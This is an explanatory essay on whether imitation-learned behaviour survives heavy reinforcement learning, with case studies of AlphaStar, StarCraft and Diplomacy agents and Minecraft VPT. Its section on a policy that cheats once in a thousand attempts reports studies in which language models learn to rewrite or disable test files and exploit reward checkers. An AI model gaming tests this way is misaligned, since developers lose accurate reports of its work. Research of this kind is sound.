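# Whether conduct learned by imitation survives heavy reinforcement-learning optimization

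## What does it mean for imitated behaviour to survive reinforcement learning, and how can it be lost?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In imitation learning, developers adjust the network until it accurately predicts what people did in recorded examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts on its own, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Many AI systems, including game-playing agents and nearly all of today's language models, are trained first by imitation and then by RL.

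Imitation comes before RL because a network that starts from random behaviour may earn no reward for a very long time, whereas one that has copied people earns some from the start. The network also picks up people's style, their characteristic mistakes, and their restraint from some actions that would earn reward. Unless developers add something to it, the RL objective contains only the reward. How much of this other behaviour remains after a long RL stage depends partly on what counts as survival.

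### The two-stage recipe

A language model first learns by imitation in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of mostly human text. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further imitation on a smaller, chosen set of demonstrations, such as helpful answers. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers have trained to match people's judgments of outputs. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the result, such as whether a final answer is right or code passes its tests. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining, including SFT, so a finding about post-training may not apply to RL alone. The imitator is the policy after imitation and before RL,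 and it is the baseline for judging whether behaviour survives.

The RL stage is simpler than its reputation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce it, for language models, to four steps: draw some prompts, have the model write several responses to each, have people or a program label the responses good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the result. The update in the last step has the form

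θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, η is the step size, the yᵢ are the M responses to prompt x, and Zᵢ is a weight that depends on how response i scored. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response yᵢ more likely. If people write the responses and every weight is 1, this is the update for imitation learning. The stages therefore differ in who writes the examples and how much each example counts. Davis and Recht draw the consequence that the model must already succeed some of the time, because if no sampled response is ever right, fine-tuning on right answers has nothing to work with.

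### Distance from the imitator

The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from an imitator π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π₀(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a and the unit is the nat. Suppose that human drivers brake at an amber light 90% of the time and drive on 10% of the time, and that an imitator has copied these rates exactly. After RL the policy brakes only half the time. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37 nats, so the order needs stating. Sometimes the order matters a great deal. A policy that always brakes has lost one of the imitator's behaviours altogether, yet KL(π ‖ π₀) comes to only 0.11 nats, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite. In other words, KL(π ‖ π₀) is large when the policy often does what the imitator almost never did, and small when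 the policy merely stops doing something the imitator did now and then.

Developers who want to keep the policy near the imitator subtract this quantity from the reward. The penalized objective is

J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[R] is the expected reward and β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. With β at zero, nothing ties the policy to the imitator except the fact that training started there. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) works out what the penalty does in GRPO, a popular algorithm for reasoning models that scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt. Each round's policy is the imitator's own distribution, reweighted by the exponential of a reward term divided by β. A response to which the imitator gave probability zero therefore stays at zero, and a small β allows very large reweighting of everything else.

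KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not in what way, so its value alone can't distinguish a policy that has become dishonest from one that has become repetitive. If an imitator cheats on 0.1% of tasks and the trained policy cheats on half of them, the divergence is 2.76 nats. If an imitator makes four independent fifty-fifty choices of wording and the trained policy always makes the same four choices, the divergence is 4 × ln 2, or 2.77 nats.

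### Skills, manner and norms

We can divide what a policy learns from people into skills, manner and norms. A skill is something the policy can do, such as factoring a polynomial or picking up a cup. Manner is how the policy does it, including its prose style and the human-like strategies and mistakes it shows. Norms are standards of conduct, such as honesty and restraint. One example is leaving the test file alone when a program fails its tests.

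Training can improve a model's skill while making its manner less human-like. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability that various language models assigned to the participants' actual responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every pairing. The average drop was small, with an effect size (Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations) of 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. Part of the drop is probably inherent to reasoning training, which rewards correct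 answers even though people often give incorrect ones.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, since post-training also includes SFT. Extra training also does not always make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from human experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks new to it (d = 0.28). *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same opening passages and describes a similar shift in prose, from ordinary human text towards a polished assistant style. Neither result shows whether the models had become less honest.

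Some people do draw conclusions about the rest of a model's behaviour from its manner. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes (2026) observes that the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers, is still mostly readable, and takes this as evidence that RLVR has changed language models far less than imitation has. A commenter objected that a text can stay readable while it is compressed, incomplete or unfaithful to the computation behind it. Byrnes accepted that readable text could hide some new machinery, and maintained only that RLVR cannot have transformed a model completely while its text stays readable. That narrower claim seems right, but it reveals little about whether norms survive, because a model can tamper with a test without needing any new vocabulary. Byrnes expects RLVR to dilute the niceness that models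 got from people, even while most of their abilities still come from imitation.

Evidence about skills carries over even less well. Skills are the easiest thing to measure because the benchmarks that test them closely resemble the rewards that trained them. A high score after RL shows that the rewarded skills survived, which we would expect whether or not manner and norms did.

### Forgetting, optimizing away and drift

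Forgetting is the loss of a behaviour through training on something else. A network stores all its behaviours in the same parameters, so an update that improves conduct in one situation can damage it in another. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that can already pick up and place objects but has never learned to open drawers. Its new task is to open a drawer and then pick up and place an object. Early in RL the robot encounters only the closed drawer. By the time it can open the drawer, it has lost the ability to handle objects and has to relearn it. The robot lost this skill even though using it was never penalised and would have earned reward once the drawer was open. Wołczyk and colleagues call the early situations CLOSE and the later ones FAR, and they measured the same pattern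 in video games and simulated robots.

One of their remedies is a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the imitator first, computed on stored situations from the earlier training. A similar penalty computed on the situations that the current policy visits failed in cases like the drawer, because it kept the robot close to a policy that had never learned to open drawers. The penalized objective for language models has a related limitation, because it compares the policy with the imitator only on the prompts used in RL training and so does not directly protect behaviour on other prompts.

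An imitated behaviour is optimized away when RL replaces it with an alternative that earns more reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically by treating a model as a mixture of fixed component policies, π = Σ wᵢπᵢ, and letting RL adjust only the weights wᵢ. The paper proves that as training continues, the weight of every component whose expected reward is below the best goes to zero, however small the gap. RL can therefore remove a human habit that has nothing wrong with it, as long as another behaviour earns slightly more reward and training lasts long enough.

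Imitated behaviour can also drift, meaning that it changes even though the change doesn't affect reward. The standard example is the chain of thought. RLVR usually scores only the final answer, so, as Byrnes notes, nothing keeps the text before it legible. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR's optimization pressure allows a model's language to drift without bound, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not.

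The reward gives drift no direction, but drift need not be random. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that among components that tie for the best reward, those with more weight at the start gain on the others. A common way of doing something can therefore crowd out a rarer one that works equally well. Experiments with random rewards hint at similar effects in real models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards unrelated to its answers raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse. Some researchers attribute the gain to clipping, a limit that the algorithm puts on each update. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes their argument that this limit leaves more room for the probabilities of already likely tokens to rise than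 for those of unlikely ones. Others suspect that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining, or think that the effect of clipping is too weak to explain the gain and that strong models improve for a different reason. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but they agree that a reward containing no information changed the model's behaviour.

These mechanisms also show which behaviour is safe. If reward depends on a behaviour in the situations that occur in training, an update that weakens the behaviour lowers the reward, and later updates strengthen it again. For this reason, a model in RLVR on mathematics will keep its algebra, but its courtesy is not protected in this way unless the reward includes it. A behaviour loses this protection if an easier substitute emerges, or if training no longer includes the situations where reward depends on the behaviour.

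RL can remove a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two characters, Alice and Bob, who faced the same multiple-choice questions under the labels A and B. Alice answered correctly under A and refused under B, and Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran RL on questions with label A only. Accuracy under A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy under B fell from 40% to zero. Bob scored nothing under A, so RL trained the model to stop speaking as Bob, and it lost his correct answers under B as a result. This looks like forgetting, since RL never touched the B questions, but the questions were identical under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge and had lost only the disposition to use it under B.

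The setup is deliberately artificial, and language models may not be such simple mixtures. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* (2026) argues that SFT works roughly this way, making some learned characters more likely without erasing the others, but that this is doubtful for RL, because heavy RL can make the chain of thought less readable and less faithful.

### A policy that cheats once in a thousand attempts

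A simple calculation shows how slowly or quickly reinforcement learning can optimize away imitated behaviour. In this example, a policy trained by imitation cheats on 0.1% of programming tasks, say by rewriting the tests, because its demonstrators occasionally did. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.6. The example omits the KL penalty, which would stop cheating from rising beyond a level that depends on β. How many updates does it take until the policy cheats half the time?

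If p is the probability of cheating, the log-odds of cheating, ln[p/(1 − p)], start at −6.91 and reach zero when p is one half. Suppose first that each update raises the log-odds by the step size times the reward gap, or 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Then p reaches one half after 6.91/0.04, or about 173, updates.

The plain policy gradient moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Here the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds. Expected reward is 0.6 + 0.4p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.4 × p(1 − p). The update is therefore 0.04 × p(1 − p), which at the start is about 0.00004, a thousandth of the update under the additive rule. Adding up the time spent at each level of log-odds gives 25 × (999 + 13.8), or about 25,300 updates, of which about 22,600 are needed to go from 0.1% to 1%. Both calculations use the same reward, step size and imitator.

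Both rules are standard. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares them: the additive rule, known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, adds each action's payoff to its score, while the softmax policy gradient first multiplies the payoff by the action's current probability. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the "natural" policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities, reduces to the same form as the additive rule for simple policies. The additive rule requires the payoff of cheating at every update, even if the policy did not cheat in that batch. A policy gradient is instead computed from attempts the policy made, and the factor p in its average update is the frequency of cheating among them.

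The speed of plain policy gradient can depend heavily on the starting policy. In an experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy that gave 5% probability to the best of three actions and 1% to a worse one came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first shifted towards the worse action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Restoring lost behaviour is similarly slow. If RL has reduced honest work to 0.1% and the developers then fix the reward, plain policy gradient takes as long to bring honest work back as it would have taken to spread the cheating.

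GRPO falls in between. It divides each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that with right-or-wrong rewards, this amounts to maximizing a rescaled version of the success probability, so GRPO has the same goal as plain policy gradient but takes a different path to it. In the cheating example with large groups, the division cancels the 0.4 gap and leaves an update of 0.1 × √(p(1 − p)).

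| Imitator's cheating rate | Additive rule | GRPO-style scaling | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115 | about 200 | about 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 173 | about 630 | about 25,300 |
| 0.01% | 231 | about 2,000 | about 250,000 |

*Updates until the policy cheats half the time, with step size 0.1.*

If cheating is ten times rarer, the wait grows by 58 updates under the additive rule and tenfold under plain policy gradient. The GRPO column also applies only if honest work scores exactly 0.6 every time. If it instead scores 1 on six tasks in ten and 0 on the others, the divisor depends mostly on the spread of honest scores, and the middle figure rises from 630 to more than 12,000.

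The assumption of large groups is also an idealization. If the policy cheats on 0.1% of attempts and GRPO compares 16 attempts at a time, only 1.6% of groups contain any cheating, and the algorithm has no cheating to reward in the rest. With 64 attempts per group, the share rises to 6.2%. GRPO therefore can't directly reward a rare behaviour until the policy happens to sample it, but after that the behaviour can spread fast.

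Experiments support this, with complications. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" (1.56%) took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" (0.31%) took 45. "Tuesday" (0.16%) had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. In log-odds, "forgotten" and "midnight" rose at nearly the same average rate, about 0.23 per step, as the additive rule predicts. "Copper" rose at little more than half that rate and "Tuesday" at about a quarter, which is consistent with a long wait for the first rewarded samples. (The baselines for "copper" and "Tuesday" are rough, equivalent to two occurrences and one in 640 stories.) Prime Intellect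 concludes that RL can amplify any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but that rare ones take longer.

A behaviour that RL teaches slowly may never appear within a given amount of training. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and tried many variants of RL on Qwen 3 models. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

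The starting rate of reward hacking also doesn't determine how soon it becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 RL runs on coding tasks with loopholes, and records when at least half of the attempts were reward hacks, meaning ways of scoring well that the designers did not intend. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. The learning rate and the order of the prompts changed the timing considerably. More attempts per prompt tended to shorten the time, as expected if the main limit is how long a policy takes to discover a hack. Timing also varied by chance. When five real runs of a recipe were used to predict the median time for five further runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%. These findings are compatible with Prime Intellect's result, which held the model and the recipe fixed and varied only the word.

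The imitation stage can supply the behaviour that RL then amplifies. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on eight models, using arithmetic puzzles whose test file the model could edit. Only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% cheated, and ran RL again. The models still almost never cheated at the start of RL, but several began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended with a cheating rate above 96%, and it solved fewer puzzles honestly as its cheating increased. Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest, which the example above does not explain. The cheating also kept a recognizable form. After the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B disabled the check in the test file almost every time it cheated, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through RL alone never edited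 that file and instead changed the puzzle's target number.

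## How much human play was left in AlphaStar after 44 days of reinforcement learning?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, is one of the best-documented cases of heavy RL on top of imitation. It first learned from recordings of human games, then spent 44 days playing against copies and variants of itself. Its developers tried to keep human strategies in its play throughout, because they expected it to win more with them. They did not publish a figure for how far the final agents had moved from the imitation-trained agents they started from. The evidence comes instead from tests that removed parts of the human data, the agents' games against people, and smaller systems built on the same plan, one of which measured the drift.

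### From human replays to the league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and produce armies, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes, and AlphaStar chooses from roughly 10²⁶ actions at each step. Players pick one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies.

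*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar's training began with imitation. DeepMind trained one network per race to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays from players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500, the top 22%. Each network also received a summary of the strategy in the replay, called the statistic z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game. In 10% of cases z was blank, so the network learned to play with or without a strategy to follow.

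DeepMind then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 replays in which the winner had a rating above 6,200. In games of Protoss against Protoss, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the public matchmaking service, the three fine-tuned imitators had an average rating of 3,699, higher than that of 84% of human players. They could make every unit in the game, and their strategies varied from one game to the next.

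Imitation worked better than some researchers had expected. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, which discusses an earlier version of AlphaStar, Irpan explains the usual worry that an imitator's small errors will lead it into situations its demonstrators rarely faced, where it will make larger errors. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the game's length. Irpan suggests that a large collection of replays from players of varied skill may already show how to recover from many mistakes.

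DeepMind then trained AlphaStar with RL in what it called a league. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Three main agents, one per race, played against themselves and against saved copies of earlier agents. Nine "exploiter" agents looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. By the end, the league contained almost 900 saved players.

Human data shaped the main agents' training in three ways:

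- **Starting weights.** Each agent began as a copy of the imitator for its race.
- **A KL penalty.** This tied each agent to its imitator for all 44 days. (The penalty in the Minecraft agents of the next section decayed instead.)
- **Rewards for following a human strategy.** In some games the agent received a z from a randomly chosen human replay and earned extra reward for matching it. One part of this reward counted the edits needed to turn the agent's build order, the sequence of its first 20 buildings and units, into the human one. The other part compared the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the game. Each part applied with a probability of 25%.

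The exploiters also kept bringing human play back into the league. A main exploiter returned to the imitator's weights every time it added a copy of itself to the league, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. The main agents therefore kept facing opponents that had recently been imitating people.

DeepMind wanted the human data mainly for exploration. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units without knowing how to use them, it loses more games, so RL discourages a strategy that might turn out to be better. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a vicious circle in which RL mostly trains the strategies that are easiest to improve, which makes the others look even worse. Both kinds of loss from the previous section contribute, because a temporary disadvantage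 in reward starts a strategy's decline and forgetting then makes the disadvantage permanent.

### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the human data with an ablation, comparing versions of the system with and without particular components. They used a reduced set-up with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, no exploiters, and 10¹⁰ training steps. They rated each agent on an Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins, using 11,000 full games per rating. On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418, and the elite bot 603.

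| Training | Test Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 | |
| Imitation alone | 936 | 787 |
| RL from the imitator's weights | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the penalty and the statistic z | 1,540 | 140 |

RL with no human data did not reach the level of the very easy bot. More surprisingly, RL that merely started from human play finished only 84 points above imitation alone. By the formula Vinyals and colleagues use for ratings within the league, an 84-point lead means winning about 55% of games, whereas a 380-point lead means winning about 72%. The complete recipe finished 604 points above imitation alone, and 520 of those points came from keeping human data in the objective after RL had begun.

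With unlimited training and a perfect optimizer, an agent trained only to win should do at least as well against its training opponents as one that is also penalized for straying from an imitator. Since the penalty made the agent stronger, it must have helped the agent either find good strategies in a limited number of steps or play better against unfamiliar opponents. DeepMind gives the first explanation. The second is also plausible, given the test opponents. Some were agents trained to follow hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and the rest were early agents from the full league. All came from training that used human data, so an agent that retained what it had learned from human play probably had an advantage against them.

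The ablation also covered only roughly a twentieth of a full run, since 44 days of training at the 50,000 steps per second reported for each agent amount to about 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps. With more training, RL without the penalty might have caught up or fallen further behind. The table also adds the components in a single order, so the 140 points for z are its contribution once the penalty is in place. Without the penalty, z might have added more.

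Elo measures strength, not resemblance to people, so an agent that played like nobody on Battle.net could still score 1,540. The ablation is good evidence that staying close to human play helped AlphaStar win, at least early in training, but it doesn't show how close AlphaStar stayed.

### Signs of survival and change in the final agents

The final agents were far stronger than the imitators. The Protoss agent's rating rose from 3,607 to 6,275, the Terran agent's from 3,947 to 6,048, and the Zerg agent's from 3,544 to 5,835. The final ratings put all three above 99.8% of ranked players. Some people have ratings this high, so AlphaStar may have come to play like better people, unlike people, or some of each.

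Vinyals and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that human habits survived. The interface gave AlphaStar some advantages over people, such as being able to select any set of its units anywhere on the map and aim more accurately at places outside its camera view. They report that the agent did not seem to exploit these advantages, "because of the human prior", meaning the habits it had learned from replays. They cite Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO who advised on the project and co-wrote the paper. He found the agent's control excellent but not superhuman, and noticed that it sometimes missed things when Wünsch did several things at once.

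This is suggestive, but the paper doesn't compare AlphaStar with an agent that lacked the human prior, so it can't show that the prior was the cause. Some of what Wünsch saw could also be due to the rules, which limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as people do.

An earlier version of AlphaStar is more informative because it played under looser limits. In December 2018 it beat Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions per minute against Komincz's 390, which DeepMind attributed partly to its having learned from replays. The comparison is imperfect because the agent's actions could be more precise than a person's, and its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either opponent's.

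Strategy appears to have changed more than pace did. Vinyals and colleagues report that the mix of units shifted throughout league training. In the earlier version, risky early attacks were popular at first but later gave way to strategies such as producing more workers than usual or sacrificing two expensive flying units to disrupt the opponent's economy.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, examined the replays of AlphaStar's games against people and found that it made only four kinds of unit in Zerg-against-Zerg games: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. That is a narrow range, given that the imitation-trained agent it started from could make every kind of unit. But the sample was small, since only six of the final agent's 30 rated games as Zerg were against Zerg opponents. Han and colleagues also point out that the best way to play this match-up may not require variety.

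Professional players described AlphaStar in very different ways. Komincz, after losing to the earlier version, remarked on its "very human style of gameplay". Diego Schwimer (Kelazhur) said the final version's speed resembled that of the best professionals but its strategies and style were "entirely its own". DeepMind chose these remarks for its announcements, and they concern different versions, but they are compatible if the agents still controlled their units in a roughly human way while choosing less human strategies.

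AlphaStar also could not handle some human strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) notes that Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon approaches such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons near the opponent's base early in the game. The paper attributes this to AlphaStar's failure to scout, or send units to see what the opponent is doing. We can't tell whether RL removed a defence that the imitator had learned or the imitator had never learned one.

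### Drift in smaller StarCraft systems

Han and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built TStarBot-X, an agent that plays only Zerg and follows AlphaStar's plan closely enough to show what may have happened inside AlphaStar. It learned by imitation from 309,571 replays and then trained in a league, where its objective included the same kinds of human data as AlphaStar's. The agent was penalized for departing from the imitator during only the first four minutes of each game, and it received rewards for matching a human z, each applied with a probability of 25%.

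Han and colleagues tracked the edit distance between the build order in z and the one the agent carried out. The distance shrank during imitation, as expected, but grew during RL, even though the agent was rewarded for keeping it small. The build order covers the opening, when that reward applied, so the agent was drifting from human play in the part of the game where training did the most to preserve it.

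The researchers then tried switching the z rewards on in every game. Over two days of training, the distance barely grew, but the agent improved far more slowly and had low win rates against its own earlier versions and the built-in bots. They could therefore hold the human openings in place, but this sacrificed more strength than they wanted, so they went back to 25%. In AlphaStar's ablation, by contrast, including human data in the objective made the agent stronger. The two results are consistent if a moderate pull towards human play helps an agent explore and a stronger pull stops it from using what it finds.

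By late in training, changing the statistic z, which gives the main agent a human strategy to follow, also made little difference to what the agent did. In several attempts to copy AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale, Han and colleagues found that the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and that most other units gradually disappeared from the league. Their league generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate, so the loss of variety may reflect too little exploration and may not have been as severe in AlphaStar.

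Their remedies relied on more human knowledge. They fine-tuned copies of the imitator on separate sets of replays featuring particular units or strategies, and started new exploiters from those copies. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as preparing the right buildings after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the agent to follow them. The final system trained for 57 days and beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

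Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found a more specific problem with rewards for following z. An agent could earn most of the reward without carrying out the human strategy, by producing the common military units on the list and skipping the few critical ones that made the strategy work. For some of their exploiters, they changed the reward to count correct items only up to the first mistake.

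*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a Terran agent from the Chinese company inspir.ai that used both a KL penalty and z rewards. To check how human the agent's play was after imitation learning, the team compared 400 of its games with 400 human games on four statistics, such as the number of barracks and the share of basic infantry among its units. The distributions had similar shapes. The paper does not report the same comparison for the agent after RL, which would have been the most direct test in any of these systems of whether human play survived.

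The reported evidence suggests that RL moved this agent towards the best human play in some respects and beyond human practice in others. Over the course of RL, its average rate rose from 250 actions per minute to about 400, despite the penalty. This made it less like the typical player in the replays but more like top professionals, who act at about that rate. Two professionals who lost to it also noticed its constant harassment and expansion, which Wang and colleagues describe as common in top-level games. In one of those matches, however, it won with a large force of landed Vikings (aircraft that can convert to fight on the ground), a strategy that people seldom used but some players later adopted.

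Two main agents in SCC's league also developed recognizably different styles, although they started from identical imitation-trained weights. They began training at different times, and each faced its own sequence of opponents. Even with the imitator and the penalty, the rest of training had considerable influence on how an agent played.

### Diplomacy, where the other players are partners

In StarCraft, human data is a tool for training an agent to win. One-on-one games with a winner and a loser have equilibrium strategies, which guarantee a certain average result whatever the opponent does. An agent that found one could abandon human play entirely, and people still couldn't exploit it.

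Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, offers no such guarantee. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and they often need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves and rely on shared expectations about how others will respond. A skilled agent that has learned different expectations may still fail to cooperate.

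In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. For the full game, the researchers seated one agent with six copies of another, so an agent that did as well as the others would take a seventh of the points. DORA fell short of that share against the strongest agents built from human data, and those agents did very badly against six DORAs. Each group had conventions that worked only among its own members. The researchers concluded that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria and that self-play alone may not lead to the one people use. The test used agents trained on human games in place of people, which is a reasonable substitution for this purpose.

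The response was to build human conventions into the agent's decisions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) contrasts its method with AlphaStar's, which applied a KL penalty during training. The new method applies one while the agent is searching for its next move. If τ(a) is the probability that the imitator gives to move a, and Q(a) is the move's estimated value, the agent aims for the policy

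π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp[Q(a)/λ]

where λ plays the part that β played in the penalized objective of the previous section. Suppose that, according to the imitator, people in some position keep an unspoken truce 90% of the time and break it 10% of the time, and that breaking it is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the agent breaks the truce 11% of the time. With λ at 0.1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 more than 99.9% of the time. In no-press Diplomacy, the method predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did, while playing much better.

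A single value of λ is awkward, however, because a high value makes the agent predict people well but play too much like an average person, while a low value makes it play for reward but expect everyone else to do the same. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) instead draws λ from a range of values. The players in the agent's model of the game therefore vary from close copies of people to near-pure reward seekers, while the agent itself plays with only a light penalty. The paper builds this planning method into self-play RL, so the agent learns to estimate the value of positions among players who behave somewhat like people.

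This design separates predicting what people would do from imitating them, whereas AlphaStar's penalty combined the two. The agent needs an accurate model of human conventions to choose good moves, and it can keep that model even where its own moves differ from human ones.

Two versions of the resulting agent, called Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both averaged higher scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and an Elo model ranked them first and third. The tournament tested whether the agents could succeed among people, where self-play had looked weakest, but it did not establish how humanlike their moves were.

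## Why did Minecraft agents lose human skills without a KL penalty?

A KL penalty can preserve skills that RL might erase, and it can also keep an agent's play human-like. These two uses are hard to separate in AlphaStar, which kept its penalty throughout training. OpenAI's Minecraft agent is a clearer case because its developers wanted only to preserve skills and let the penalty weaken as training went on. A version they trained without the penalty stopped improving early, and they concluded that it had forgotten skills before it could use them.

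### From web videos to a diamond pickaxe

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a randomly generated world of blocks and turn them into tools. The web has many videos of people playing, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. To infer the missing actions, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid contractors to play while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a separate network, an "inverse dynamics model", which infers the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not trained on.

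The researchers used this model to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a policy to predict the labelled actions from past frames only. This policy, which they call the foundation model, acts 20 times a second through a virtual mouse and keyboard. It can chop down trees, craft planks, swim and hunt, but in an hour it made only 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The researchers then trained it further, still by imitation, on videos of players' first minutes in a new world. The resulting "early-game model" made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills.

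The goal in RL was to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, a task that usually takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig for diamonds. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, and the rewards were larger for later items. Training lasted about 1.3 million episodes.

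| Starting policy | KL penalty | Reward per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

*Results of RL in VPT. The last reward figure is the maximum that the reward rules allow for those four items.*

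The random policy failed because it almost never earned reward. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and a policy that attacks half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of choosing attack on 60 given steps in a row.

The KL penalty keeps the agent close to an imitator, so it can't help with a skill that the imitator almost never shows. In the run that started from the foundation model, the agent never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think this was because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the right materials.

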